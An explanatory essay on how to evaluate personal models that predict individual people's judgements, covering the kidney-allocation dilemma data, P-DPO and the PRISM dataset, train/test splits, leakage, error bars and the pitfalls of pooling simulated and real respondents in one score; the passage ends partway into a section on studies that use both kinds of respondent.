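# Predicting individual human judgements: testing personal models on simulated and on real people

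## What does it mean to predict one person's judgements?

A personal model bases its predictions on data about one person. Researchers build personal models to predict how that person will answer a question, rate a text or settle a dilemma they have not yet seen, often so that a chatbot or decision aid can adapt to its user. Many of these models are now built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

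In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and told them each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In one of their datasets, 132 people each decided forty such pairs. Suppose one of these people finishes her forty pairs and is given another. One patient is 32, has no dependents and took two drinks a day. The other is 55, does not drink and has two dependents. What would a model have to get right about her next answer?

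Most people favour younger patients and lighter drinkers, so a model can often predict her choices from that pattern alone. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports human answers to fourteen fixed scenarios of the same kind. About 83 per cent of those answers favoured the more popular patient, so a rule that always named that patient would have matched them without any information about the respondents. Other parts of her judgement are particular to her, such as how much drinking she will overlook for the sake of a dependent child, or whether age outweighs everything else. She may also have no settled view on some pairs. One version of the dataset let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing, and many did.

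Each pair of patients is an *item*, meaning the question, dilemma or pair of responses that someone judges. A *judgement* is one recorded answer by one respondent to one item, whether a choice, rating, ranking or verdict. The obvious alternative to a personal model is a *pooled model*, which is trained on everyone's judgements together and predicts the same answer for every person.

In work on chatbots the items are mostly pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the usual tool is a *reward model*, which scores responses by how much a person, or people in general, would prefer them. The standard way of turning scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model:

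$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula has no term for the person judging. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that on its training data a pooled reward model of this kind amounts to majority voting. If seven people in ten always prefer the longer of two summaries and the other three always prefer the shorter, the fitted probability for the longer one is 0.7 for all ten. The error is 0.3 for each of the seven and 0.7 for each of the three.

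A personal reward model replaces $r$ with a separate function $R_u$ for each user $u$. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) define the problem formally in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Researchers can infer $R_u$ only from which response the user picked in each pair, often for no more than 5 to 15 pairs. The model adapts to those pairs, then predicts the user's choices on others, and its score is the share it predicts correctly. This is difficult because the data are scarce and the choices do not come with reasons. Someone who picked the shorter response may have wanted brevity, disliked the longer one's tone, or disagreed with its claims.

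### Three ways to build a personal model

The most literal approach is to fit a separate small model for each person. Dickerson and colleagues did this with the kidney data. For each of the 132 respondents, they fitted a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients) and a small neural network to twenty decisions, then used each model to predict that respondent's other twenty. Where respondents had to choose a patient, the trees were right 76.6 per cent of the time and the networks 82.4 per cent.

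For language models, the counterpart is a small add-on for each user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the large model's weight matrices unchanged and adds to some of them the product of two much narrower matrices, so training adjusts relatively few numbers. One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) per User gives every user a private pair of these matrices on top of a common model. According to *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), the same fitted update is then used for all of that user's queries. Two drawbacks, according to *PLUME* (2026), are that storage grows with every user and that a module with many free parameters easily overfits when its user has supplied little data.

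Sharing one large model and using a short learned vector to adjust it to each person's preferences avoids much of this. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a family of reward models that work this way, which differ mainly in how they obtain the vector. Some learn it during training from the judgements of people in the training data, while others train an additional network to infer it when the model is used. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), all users share the two LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, and a vector $z_u$ between them scales their components for each user. The network needs only a few interactions to estimate $z_u$ for a new user, with no further training. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that users with similar preferences end up close together in the space of vectors. The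 appeal of all these methods is that a person with ten judgements can therefore benefit from the thousands that others have made.

Researchers can also prompt a general language model with information about the person, without training anything. This information may be a list of the person's past answers or a *persona*, a description of the person that the model uses to answer as them. Ryan and colleagues combine the two. Their method has a language model guess the reasons behind a user's earlier choices, keeps the guesses that best predict choices held back for checking, writes a persona from them, and adds the most informative earlier choices as examples.

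Dickerson and colleagues tried the plain version on the kidney data. They prompted each language model to represent a user's values, gave it twenty of that user's decisions, and asked for the next one. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 51 and 64 per cent, little better than without the examples and well below the small per-person models. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because three numbers describe each patient and a tree can work on those numbers directly, and because developers have since released much stronger language models. The same researchers also fitted trees and networks to the whole group's answers, and these reached about 77 per cent on a different split of the data. Only the per-person network clearly beats that figure, which is some evidence that the network, unlike the per-person tree, has learned what distinguishes one respondent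 from another.

### A shared model in detail: P-DPO

Li and colleagues' own method, personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO), belongs to the shared-model family. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. P-DPO adds a representation of the person who expressed the preference.

In the version that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used for an experiment with real and simulated users, the representation of person $i$ is

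$$e_i = V \cdot w_i$$

$V$ is a bank of $K$ components that all users share, and $w_i$ is a list of $K$ weights specific to person $i$. Their product is the sum of the components, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. Each component is a block of $T_u \times d$ numbers, where $T_u$ is the number of artificial tokens that represent the user and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that the language model uses to represent a single token (a word or a piece of one). Kirk and colleagues set $T_u$ to 10, so ten artificial tokens go in front of the user's prompt and steer the response. Training adjusts $V$ and all the $w_i$ together with the language model.

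The components take whatever form helps to fit the judgements; nobody decides in advance that one stands for brevity and another for warmth. If each person had only one nonzero weight, people would fall into $K$ separate clusters, which is why Li and colleagues call this a cluster-based user model. They also tried giving each person an unrestricted block of numbers, as an offset from a common block. With 1,500 people, ten tokens and $K = 10$, unrestricted blocks take $15{,}000 \times d$ numbers, while the mix takes $100 \times d$ for the bank and 15,000 for the weights. When $d$ runs into the thousands, the mix needs less than a hundredth as many numbers.

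The quantity that training minimises is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_1,\,y_2,\,u)\sim \mathcal{D}_P}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta(u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(\Delta(u_0)\big)\Big]$$

with

$$\Delta(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_P(y_1 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_P(y_2 \mid x, u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The symbols are:

- $\mathcal{D}_P$, the dataset. Each entry holds a prompt $x$, the response $y_1$ that the person preferred, the response $y_2$ that the person rejected, and the person's identifier $u$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all entries.
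- $\pi_{SFT}$, the language model before preference training, and $\pi_P$, the personalised model in training. $\pi_P(y_1 \mid x, u)$ is the probability with which the personalised model would produce $y_1$ in reply to $x$ for user $u$.
- $\beta$, a positive number that controls how far $\pi_P$ may move away from $\pi_{SFT}$.
- $u_0$, a generic identifier that stands for nobody in particular and has a vector $e_0$ of its own.
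- $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the person-specific and the generic term.

Each fraction compares the probability of a response after training with its probability before. $\Delta(u)$ is therefore positive when training has increased the probability of the response this person preferred relative to the one she rejected. It takes the place of the difference between two reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the logarithm of the fraction is 2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. $\Delta(u)$ is then 0.5, which $\sigma$ converts to a predicted probability of 62 per cent that she prefers $y_1$. If the same calculation with the generic identifier yields 0.1, the prediction for a stranger is 52 per cent, and the difference between the two predictions is due to her vector. Training a text generator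 with P-DPO therefore also produces a personal reward model, which a researcher can score on held-out judgements.

The loss counts every judgement twice, once with the vector for the person who made it and once with the generic vector $e_0$. If $\alpha$ were 1, the generic vector would not be trained and the model could not make sensible predictions for a new person, while an $\alpha$ of 0 would leave the individual weights untrained. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their controlled tests. For a person who supplied no training data, the model uses $e_0$, so its predictions are roughly those of a pooled model unless it also has a text description to use.

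Ordinary DPO on the pooled data has the same form without $u$ and is the natural comparison. Kirk and colleagues caution that, because different people ask about different things, a pooled model that learns which style suits which kind of prompt may seem to suit individuals even though it has no information about who they are.

### Data that record who preferred what

All of these methods need judgements that carry an identifier for the person who made them, which many feedback datasets discard. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset, collected at the end of 2023, that keeps it. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries. Each filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI system should behave, then held up to six conversations with language models. Some conversations were on any subject, some on a subject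 that mattered to the participant personally, and some on a subject that was controversial in the participant's community.

Up to four different models replied to the opening prompt. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and the participant rated two more replies at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses from 21 models, or about 45 ratings per person. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey profile. Researchers can turn the ratings into pairs of preferred and rejected replies for P-DPO, write a persona from the profile, or do both.

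The dataset's participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them seldom judged the same item, which makes it hard to tell an unusual person from an unusual question. All participants speak English, and although the sample includes census-matched groups from the United Kingdom and the United States, overall it leans towards white, Western and educated people. Even so, the dataset is rich by the standards of the field. Ryan and colleagues had 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models, but only 131 of those users had left enough suitable judgements to test personal models.

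### Predictor and source

A language model can have two roles in this research that are easy to confuse. As a *predictor*, it predicts a real person's answer, and the researcher checks the prediction against that person's recorded judgement. The prompted models in the kidney study were predictors. As a *source*, it supplies judgements that the researcher uses to train or grade another model. A language model used as a source is a *simulated respondent*, which is a language model or other program whose answers a researcher records as if a participant had given them.

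Li and colleagues used language models in place of people at several points. In one test, GPT-4 chose between responses according to six written preference profiles, each treated as a user. In another, they trained P-DPO on the judgements of real PRISM participants, but used GPT-4o to evaluate it. GPT-4o was given each participant's profile and earlier feedback, and chose the better answer on that participant's behalf. It chose P-DPO over ordinary DPO more than 60 per cent of the time, but this figure reflects GPT-4o's predictions of what the participants would prefer. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also used GPT-4o in place of people, to test methods that infer a user's preferred style, and found that results from human participants diverged widely from the simulation.

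The same model with the same prompt can be either a predictor or a source. If GPT-4o misjudges a participant when it is the predictor, its score falls, but when it is the source, the mistake becomes part of the answer key. A personal model then earns credit for reproducing that mistake.

Researchers accept this risk because collecting answers from people is expensive and slow. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or nearly £16,000 for 1,500 participants before any other cost, and collection took a month. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) write that simulated answers are attractive because they are low-cost, nearly instant and available at scale; some proponents add that a simulated respondent does not tire of long questionnaires. Hullman and colleagues also distinguish two ways of using such answers. The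 first treats them as interchangeable with human data once they have matched human results in a related setting. The second keeps a human sample and uses it to correct statistically for the simulation's errors. Tests of personalisation methods have mostly relied on simulated users alone, which led Kirk and colleagues to bring back 530 of the original PRISM participants for PRISM-X.

Another advantage of simulation is that the researcher knows the respondent's true preferences. Li and colleagues took ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, discarded their actual preferences, and had a program assign seven of them a preference for the longer summary and three a preference for the shorter. They could then work out the ideal output in advance, since the best summary for someone who always prefers the shorter text is an empty one. After training, P-DPO produced empty summaries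 for the three workers, although the training data contained none. A test on real people could not have shown as clearly that the vectors had captured the preference. But the program applied one preference about length without exception, and the judgements of the woman with the forty kidney decisions are probably less consistent.

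## How should one person's judgements be split into training and test data?

To test whether a model can predict the next decision of the woman with the forty kidney pairs, a researcher has to train it on some of her past decisions and test it on the rest. The choice of which decisions to hold back for testing affects what the score is evidence for.

A *within-person split* uses some of a person's judgements for training and the rest for testing. A *between-person split* tests on people whose judgements were not used in training. Researchers can also split by time or by item, which gives five common designs.

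| Split | What the researcher holds back | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random within-person | A random share of each person's judgements | The model can fill in missing answers from people it trained on |
| Time-ordered within-person | Each person's latest judgements | The model can predict the next answers of people it trained on |
| New items | Everyone's judgements on certain items | The model can predict known people's answers to items that nobody in the training data has judged |
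| New people | Every judgement by certain people | The model works for strangers, on items that others have already judged |
| New people with new items | Every judgement by certain people, scored only on items absent from training | The model works for strangers on unfamiliar items |

A within-person score measures how well a model predicts people it was trained on, so even a high score is no evidence about strangers. That is enough if the model will only serve those people, but a chatbot company that gains new users every day needs one of the splits in the last two rows.

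Those two rows raise a problem, because a personal model needs some data about a person before it can make a personal prediction. The usual solution is to train the shared parts of the model on one group of people, then give it a few judgements by each member of a second group and score it on their remaining ones. Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, this way. Of its 723 PRISM users, 280 are for training, 65 for tuning and 378 for testing, with heavy and light users spread evenly over the three groups. Each test user's judgements are divided into a context set, which the model may use to adapt, and a target set, which determines the score. The design therefore combines a between-person split for the shared model with a within-person split for the adaptation.

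### The kidney decisions, twenty and twenty

The kidney study uses a simpler design. Each of the 132 respondents judged a separate series of forty pairs of randomly generated patients. Dickerson and colleagues gave each predictor twenty earlier decisions by one respondent and tested it on the remaining twenty. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the version in which respondents had to choose a patient and the version in which they could also flip a coin.

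| Predictor | Forced choice, no decisions supplied | Forced choice, 20 supplied | Coin flip allowed, no decisions supplied | Coin flip allowed, 20 supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language models | 58.6 | 58.4 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| Decision tree per respondent | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
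| Neural network per respondent | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

In the forced-choice version, the twenty decisions helped four of the eight language models and hurt the other four. The tree and the network used the same decisions far better, so the decisions did contain useful information.

This time-ordered within-person split supports the fairly narrow claim that twenty decisions about age, drinking and dependents are enough to predict most of the same person's next twenty decisions about those attributes. A 133rd respondent would have no network until she had made some decisions of her own. The claim also does not extend to other kinds of patient description, such as those elsewhere in the study that add serious crimes committed or years on the waiting list. A tree trained on three attributes has no branch for a criminal record, whereas a prompted language model can at least attempt an answer.

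The study split the data differently for its pooled models, which trained on everyone's first thirty decisions, 3,960 in all, and predicted everyone's last ten. The pooled network scored 76.6 per cent, the pooled tree 77.6, and the best of four language models that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data 76.7. The per-person networks scored 82.4 per cent, but the difference can't be attributed to personalisation alone, because the pooled models had thirty training decisions from each person instead of twenty and their test covered only the end of each series. For a clean comparison, both kinds of model would have to train on the first thirty decisions and predict the last ten.

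The pooled split also puts decisions from all 132 respondents in both the training and test data, so strictly speaking the pooled scores are not evidence of how well a model predicts new people either. In practice this probably matters little, because one person's thirty decisions are less than one per cent of the training data and a pooled model has no information about whose they are.

### Splitting by person or by time

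Researchers in clinical machine learning face the same choice, between record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation, and have disputed which is right. Cross-validation means holding back a different part of the data for testing in each of several rounds. A record-wise split assigns each record to a part separately, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a patient's records together. If twenty people, ten of them with Parkinson's disease, each record their voice fifty times, a model tested with a record-wise split can learn to recognise the twenty voices and attach the right diagnosis to each. It would score almost perfectly but fail on a new patient, because it has learned nothing about the disease.

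That argument for subject-wise splits is strong for diagnosis but weaker for a device that calibrates itself on its owner's earlier recordings. A subject-wise test without calibration would make such a device look worse than it is in use. Personal models of judgement resemble the calibrated device because they are supposed to recognise the person. A within-person split is therefore legitimate for them, as long as nobody quotes the score as if it applied to new users.

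LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a widely used benchmark, can be split by user or by time. Its tasks include predicting the rating from 1 to 5 that a user gave a product and paraphrasing a tweet in the user's style. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes the user split as training on 100 users and testing on 50 others, and the time split as training on users' early histories and testing on what they did later. Researchers choose between the two according to purpose. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) uses the user split because it studies the "cold start", the period when a system knows little about someone. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) uses the time split to study whether a user's recent documents are more helpful than old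 ones.

The choice of split can change the conclusion about whether a user's history helps. *LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark for longer texts, tests the language model LLaMA2-7B under both a split by user and a split by time. It uses ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in words between the generated text and the user's own. For emails, adding material retrieved from the user's history raised the score from 0.177 to 0.355 under the split by user, but only from 0.183 to 0.299 under the split by time. For scientific abstracts, it made no difference under the split by user (0.351 either way) and lowered the score from 0.352 to 0.329 under the split by time. The two splits also contain different test texts, so timing may not fully explain these differences.

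The natural way to split a person's survey answers is by a cut-off date. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used Dutch respondents' answers from before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers.

### How test answers leak into training

Even a well-chosen split fails if information about the test answers reaches the model in some other way. This is called leakage, and data on personal judgements are unusually prone to it because one person's judgements are closely connected.

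Near-duplicate items are the simplest case. If the random kidney pairs used the same values as the study's fixed scenarios (four ages, three levels of drinking and three numbers of dependents), there would be 36 possible patients and 630 possible pairs. A test pair would exactly repeat one of the twenty training pairs only about 3 per cent of the time, but near-duplicates would be much more common. Once a model has been trained on a respondent's choice of an 18-year-old over an otherwise identical 55-year-old, it has little left to learn about a 32-year-old and an otherwise identical 90-year-old. This overlap is fine if the future pairs will be of the same kind, but it becomes a leak when a researcher presents the score as evidence about dilemmas in general.

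A subtler duplicate arises when researchers turn ratings into pairs. Ryan and colleagues formed every possible pair from the PRISM ratings, which makes six pairs from four replies to an opening prompt, and dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings. If the training data show that a participant preferred the first reply to the second and the second to the third, they imply that she preferred the first to the third. If that last pair were in the test set, a model could get it right by simple deduction.

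Pairs from the same conversation can leak answers even more directly. Because each PRISM conversation continued with the highest-rated model, the text of the second turn includes the winning reply from the first. A model with the second turn among its training examples can read off the answer to a test question about the first. Splitting pairs at random would make this common. In PersonalRewardBench, the median PRISM user has 22 pairs from 5 conversations, or about four pairs per conversation. If each of four pairs had an equal chance of going into the training or test data, seven in eight conversations would have pairs in both.

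All of a person's judgements from the same conversation should go in either the training data or the test data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, split the data this way when they tested a personal reward model on PRISM. The model adapted to each user only on judgements from that user's conversations other than the one being tested.

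A random within-person split also lets a model use later answers to predict earlier ones. Suppose a respondent is choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. She might consider each pair separately at first, then settle on "always the younger patient" around the fifteenth pair. If her thirty-fifth decision is in the training set and her twelfth is in the test set, the model is trained on answers that follow a rule she had not yet adopted at the twelfth. This could raise or lower the score, but a deployed model would not have its user's future answers. A time-ordered split avoids the problem by training only on answers given before those in the test set.

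Training on other people's answers to the test item counts as leakage only for some claims. A shared model trained on a thousand answers to a dilemma learns the popular answer, and will usually predict the next person's answer correctly without any information about her. That is legitimate on a platform where everybody answers the same questionnaire. But it invalidates a claim that the model can predict answers to new items, and it inflates any claim that the model has learned the individual's judgements. Such a score therefore needs the average human answer as a baseline. The random kidney pairs largely avoid the problem because every respondent had a different series.

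Finally, researchers can leak the test answers by trying several settings and keeping whichever scores best on them. This inflates the score more when they tune for each person than when they tune for the whole group. Suppose ten settings each have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and make independent errors. A researcher who picks the best of the ten separately for each person, on that person's twenty test answers, will report about 85 per cent. Picking one setting for the whole group of 132 inflates the score by only a point or two. With personal models, tuning for each person is tempting because it seems natural to let everyone have their own settings. The safe procedure is to choose the settings on a third portion of the person's data, as Ryan and colleagues do when they test guesses about a user's motives on choices held back from the context set. But their Chatbot Arena users had a median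 of only seven judgements each, which are hard to split three ways.

### Known and new users in one experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the same method on people in its training data, which they call the in-user protocol, and on people outside it, the out-of-user protocol. They had trained a language model, macro2mind, to forecast prices on prediction markets, and wanted to know whether it could also produce useful training data about individuals. For 600 participants in Twin-2K-500, a collection of detailed survey records, macro2mind wrote new questions and answered them as each participant would. The researchers trained a separate model of the same size, the student, on these simulated judgements. They then scored it on participants' real answers to questions from behavioural-economics experiments and questions about whether they would buy a product at a given price.

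The out-of-user test covered 100 people who had contributed nothing to the training data, though the student still received 64 survey answers from each of them and six of their answers to questions of the same kind as the test questions. The in-user test covered 200 of the 600 participants for whom macro2mind had generated training data. Unusually, the student had trained on simulated answers attributed to these people rather than on their real answers.

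| Student model | In-user accuracy | Out-of-user accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.9 | 44.5 |
| After training on data from macro2mind's original base model | 53.0 | 46.8 |
| After training on data from macro2mind | 61.3 | 60.0 |

Training improved the student model's predictions by 10.4 points for known users and 15.5 points for strangers, so the method evidently does not depend on having practised on the person. After training, strangers were only 1.3 points harder to predict than known users, but this gap is a less clear measure of generalisation because the student was already 6.4 points better on known users before training. The two groups, or the example answers supplied with them, therefore differed in difficulty from the start.

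It is less clear what the student learned about individuals. Zhao and colleagues rejected any generated question too close to a test question and excluded all forty real products. But when macro2mind chose its answers, its prompt included the distribution of real participants' answers under the corresponding experimental condition, or the share who bought at the same relative price. The student could therefore learn the popular answer from the training data. For the in-user group, the distributions included the tested people's own answers, although each was only one among many. The researchers removed these 200 people from the distributions they used for the other 400 participants.

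The base model received the same distributions, and its data raised out-of-user accuracy by only 2.3 points, so access to the popular answers cannot by itself explain the result. But macro2mind may have made better use of those answers, since it was trained to forecast the behaviour of crowds. The out-of-user result therefore shows that the method works for new people, but not how much of the improvement comes from knowing them individually.

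### Error bars for one person and for many

Scores for single people are very imprecise. If a model has a true accuracy of $p$ for someone and the test has $n$ items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 70 per cent accuracy and the kidney study's 20 test items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20} = 0.102$, or about 10 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so if the model gets 14 of 20 right for a respondent, its true accuracy for that person could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. With four test items, about as many as a typical Chatbot Arena user's data would allow, the standard error is 23 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 84 test items from the same person. Statements such as "the model works well for this user and badly for that one" therefore need far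 more data from each person than most studies collect.

Averages over many people are much more precise, though less so than they first appear. The 132 respondents supply 2,640 test decisions, and if all of these were independent, an average accuracy of 70 per cent would have a standard error of 0.9 points. They are not independent, because some people are easier to predict than others. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between people, and $N$ the number of people. The standard error of the average is then

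$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{n}\right)}$$

The first term in the brackets is the real variation between people and the second is the noise in measuring each of them. If $\tau$ is 10 points, the standard error for the kidney study rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points. The gap between the naive and correct formulas widens as the number of judgements per person grows. With 100 test decisions from each respondent, the naive formula gives 0.4 points and the correct one 0.95. Recruiting another 132 people and asking everyone, including the original respondents, for only 20 test decisions would reduce the standard error to 0.87 points with fewer than half as many decisions. This is because the first term's contribution to the standard error shrinks only when $N$ grows, not when the same people give more answers.

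Researchers seldom need to estimate $\tau$, because they can use the clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole people. They draw 132 people at random with replacement from the 132 respondents, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and include all of a person's test judgements each time that person is drawn. They compute the average accuracy, repeat the draw a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Resampling single judgements instead would reproduce the naive interval.

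To compare two models, researchers should compute the difference between them for each person before resampling, since a respondent who is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other. The per-person networks in the kidney study beat the trees by 5.9 points. Even if that difference had a standard deviation of 15 points across respondents, its standard error would be 1.3 points, and the confidence interval would run from about 3 to 8 points. So the networks' advantage is probably real, at least for people like these respondents.

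An interval based only on resampling people leaves out variation from the choice of questions and from randomness in training. Everyone in Zhao and colleagues' experiment answered questions from the same small set, thirteen from behavioural economics and forty about prices. Testing another thousand people on these questions would hardly help to predict the student's accuracy on a new one, so a claim about new questions also requires resampling the questions. The researchers also trained every student with the same random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Training again on the same data with a different seed could produce somewhat different accuracies.

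## What does a single score over real and simulated respondents show?

An average can be precise but uninformative if it pools cases on which the model performs very differently. A test set that pools different kinds of cases is a *mixed test set*, and most tests of personal models are mixed in more than one way.

When a model is tested on more than one person, its average accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is for each of them. An average of 70 per cent could mean that the model is right 70 per cent of the time for everyone, or 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 50 per cent for the other half, which is no better than chance on two-way choices.

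Most tests also mix contested items, on which people divide, with uncontested ones, on which nearly everyone agrees. Suppose four fifths of the items are uncontested, and a pooled model and a personal model both get 95 per cent of those right. On the contested items, the pooled model scores 55 per cent and the personal model 65. Their overall scores are then 87 and 89 per cent. The personal model's ten-point advantage on contested items becomes two points overall because knowing the individual doesn't help on the uncontested items, which make up most of the test.

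Mixing real and simulated respondents in one score is a bigger problem than including predictable people or uncontested items. Those are at least part of what a deployed model will have to predict, so an average that includes them describes its performance in use. Simulated respondents will never use the product, and their share of the test set depends on how many the researcher chose to generate.

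### Averaging over judgements or over people

Before combining any groups, a researcher has to decide whether to average over judgements or over people. Suppose one user supplies 200 test judgements and nine others supply 20 each. The model is right 90 per cent of the time for the first user and 60 per cent for each of the others. Averaging over judgements gives 288 correct out of 380, or 76 per cent. Averaging over people, so that each person's accuracy counts equally, gives 63 per cent.

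Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A platform estimating how many errors it will make should average over judgements, because heavy users contribute more of them. The average over people is the right one for claiming that a method can learn individuals. In the kidney study, everyone had twenty test decisions, so the two averages are the same.

The average over respondents and the average over judgements can differ widely when some respondents are simulated, because a program can answer as many items as the researcher's budget allows. A test set might contain 100 real people with 20 judgements each and 100 simulated respondents with 80 each. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time on the real people and 90 per cent of the time on the simulated ones would score 75 per cent averaged over respondents and 84 per cent averaged over judgements.

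### The arithmetic of a mixed score

If $p$ is the simulated share of whatever the researcher averages, then

$$A_{\text{mixed}} = p \times A_{\text{simulated}} + (1-p) \times A_{\text{real}}$$

With 80 per cent simulated judgements and the accuracies above, the mixed score is $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84$ per cent. If the model falls to chance on real people, so that $A_{\text{real}}$ is 50 per cent, the mixed score is still 82 per cent. On a test of 1,000 judgements, the standard error of the 84 per cent is at least 1.2 points, so a model that had learned nothing about real people would be hard to tell from one that had learned a little.

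A reader also can't work out the model's accuracy on real respondents from the mixed score. If a paper reports only an overall score of 84 per cent and that 80 per cent of the respondents were simulated, accuracy on real respondents could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the model was perfect on simulated ones, to 100 per cent, if it was right 80 per cent of the time on simulated ones.

The formula also affects which methods researchers select. When simulated respondents count for 80% of the mixed score, a one-point improvement on them raises it by 0.8 points, while the same improvement on real people raises it by 0.2. Researchers who tune a method on the mixed score will therefore mostly tune it to the simulation. In the invented comparison below, method B scores eight points higher on real people.

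| Method | Simulated respondents | Real respondents | Mixed score, 80% simulated | Mixed score, 50% simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 58 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| B | 86 | 66 | 82.0 | 76.0 |

Method A has the higher score on the test with 80 per cent simulated judgements and the lower score on the test with 50 per cent. It leads by six points on the simulated respondents and trails by eight on the real ones, so the order changes when about 57 per cent of the judgements are simulated.

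When papers test on different mixes of simulated and real respondents, a method that is better on both groups can still get a lower overall score. A method that scores 88 per cent on simulated respondents and 58 per cent on real ones gets 85 per cent on a test set that is nine tenths simulated. A method that scores 90 and 60 per cent gets 75 per cent if half of its test set is simulated. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled in different proportions.

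A personal model's accuracy on simulated respondents depends partly on how the researcher configures the simulation. Cummins (2025) compared 252 ways of configuring a simulated sample and found that they varied substantially in how well they reproduced the rank order of human participants, the distribution of their answers and the correlations between questionnaire scales. Two teams could therefore test the same personal model with the same share of simulated respondents and get different mixed scores only because they prompted the simulator differently.

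### A real person in training and her twin in the test set

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent that researchers build from the records of one real, identified participant. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes a typical construction. A language model receives a participant's interview transcript, their answers to other survey questions, or both, and answers new questions as that participant. The prompt leaves out the items to be predicted. For the Big Five personality questionnaire, it also leaves out every answer about the trait in question.

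These precautions stop the twin from copying an answer, but they do not help when the twin is a test case for another model. Suppose the woman with the forty kidney decisions is in the training data, and her twin, which has the same forty decisions in its prompt, is in the test set as a new respondent. The two have different identifiers, so this looks like a between-person split. But the twin answers new pairs by extrapolating from decisions that the personal model has already trained on. After adapting to a few of the twin's judgements, the model can give the twin a user vector close to the woman's and predict the rest from what it learned about her.

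A high score in this test shows that two programs extrapolate the same forty decisions in similar ways. The woman has not judged the new pairs, and she might disagree with both programs.

Information can also leak in the other direction. If the twin's answers are in the training data and the woman's later decisions are in the test set, the test is sound only if nobody used those decisions to build the twin. To prevent this, researchers should give a person and all of her twins one shared identifier and keep them on the same side of any between-person split. For a within-person split, they should build the twin only from the training portion of her judgements.

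### Studies that use both kinds of respondent

*BlossomPsy* (Huang, 2026) pools real and simulated test-takers in one score. BlossomPsy is a chatbot that infers a person's type under the Myers-Briggs scheme, a popular but disputed personality framework with four either-or dimensions, such as extrovert or introvert. It talks with the test-taker and, if it is still unsure, asks them to choose between photographs. Huang compared the types it inferred with the results of a Chinese version of the standard questionnaire. The system therefore predicts a questionnaire result rather than a judgement on a particular item, but the problem with the score is the same.

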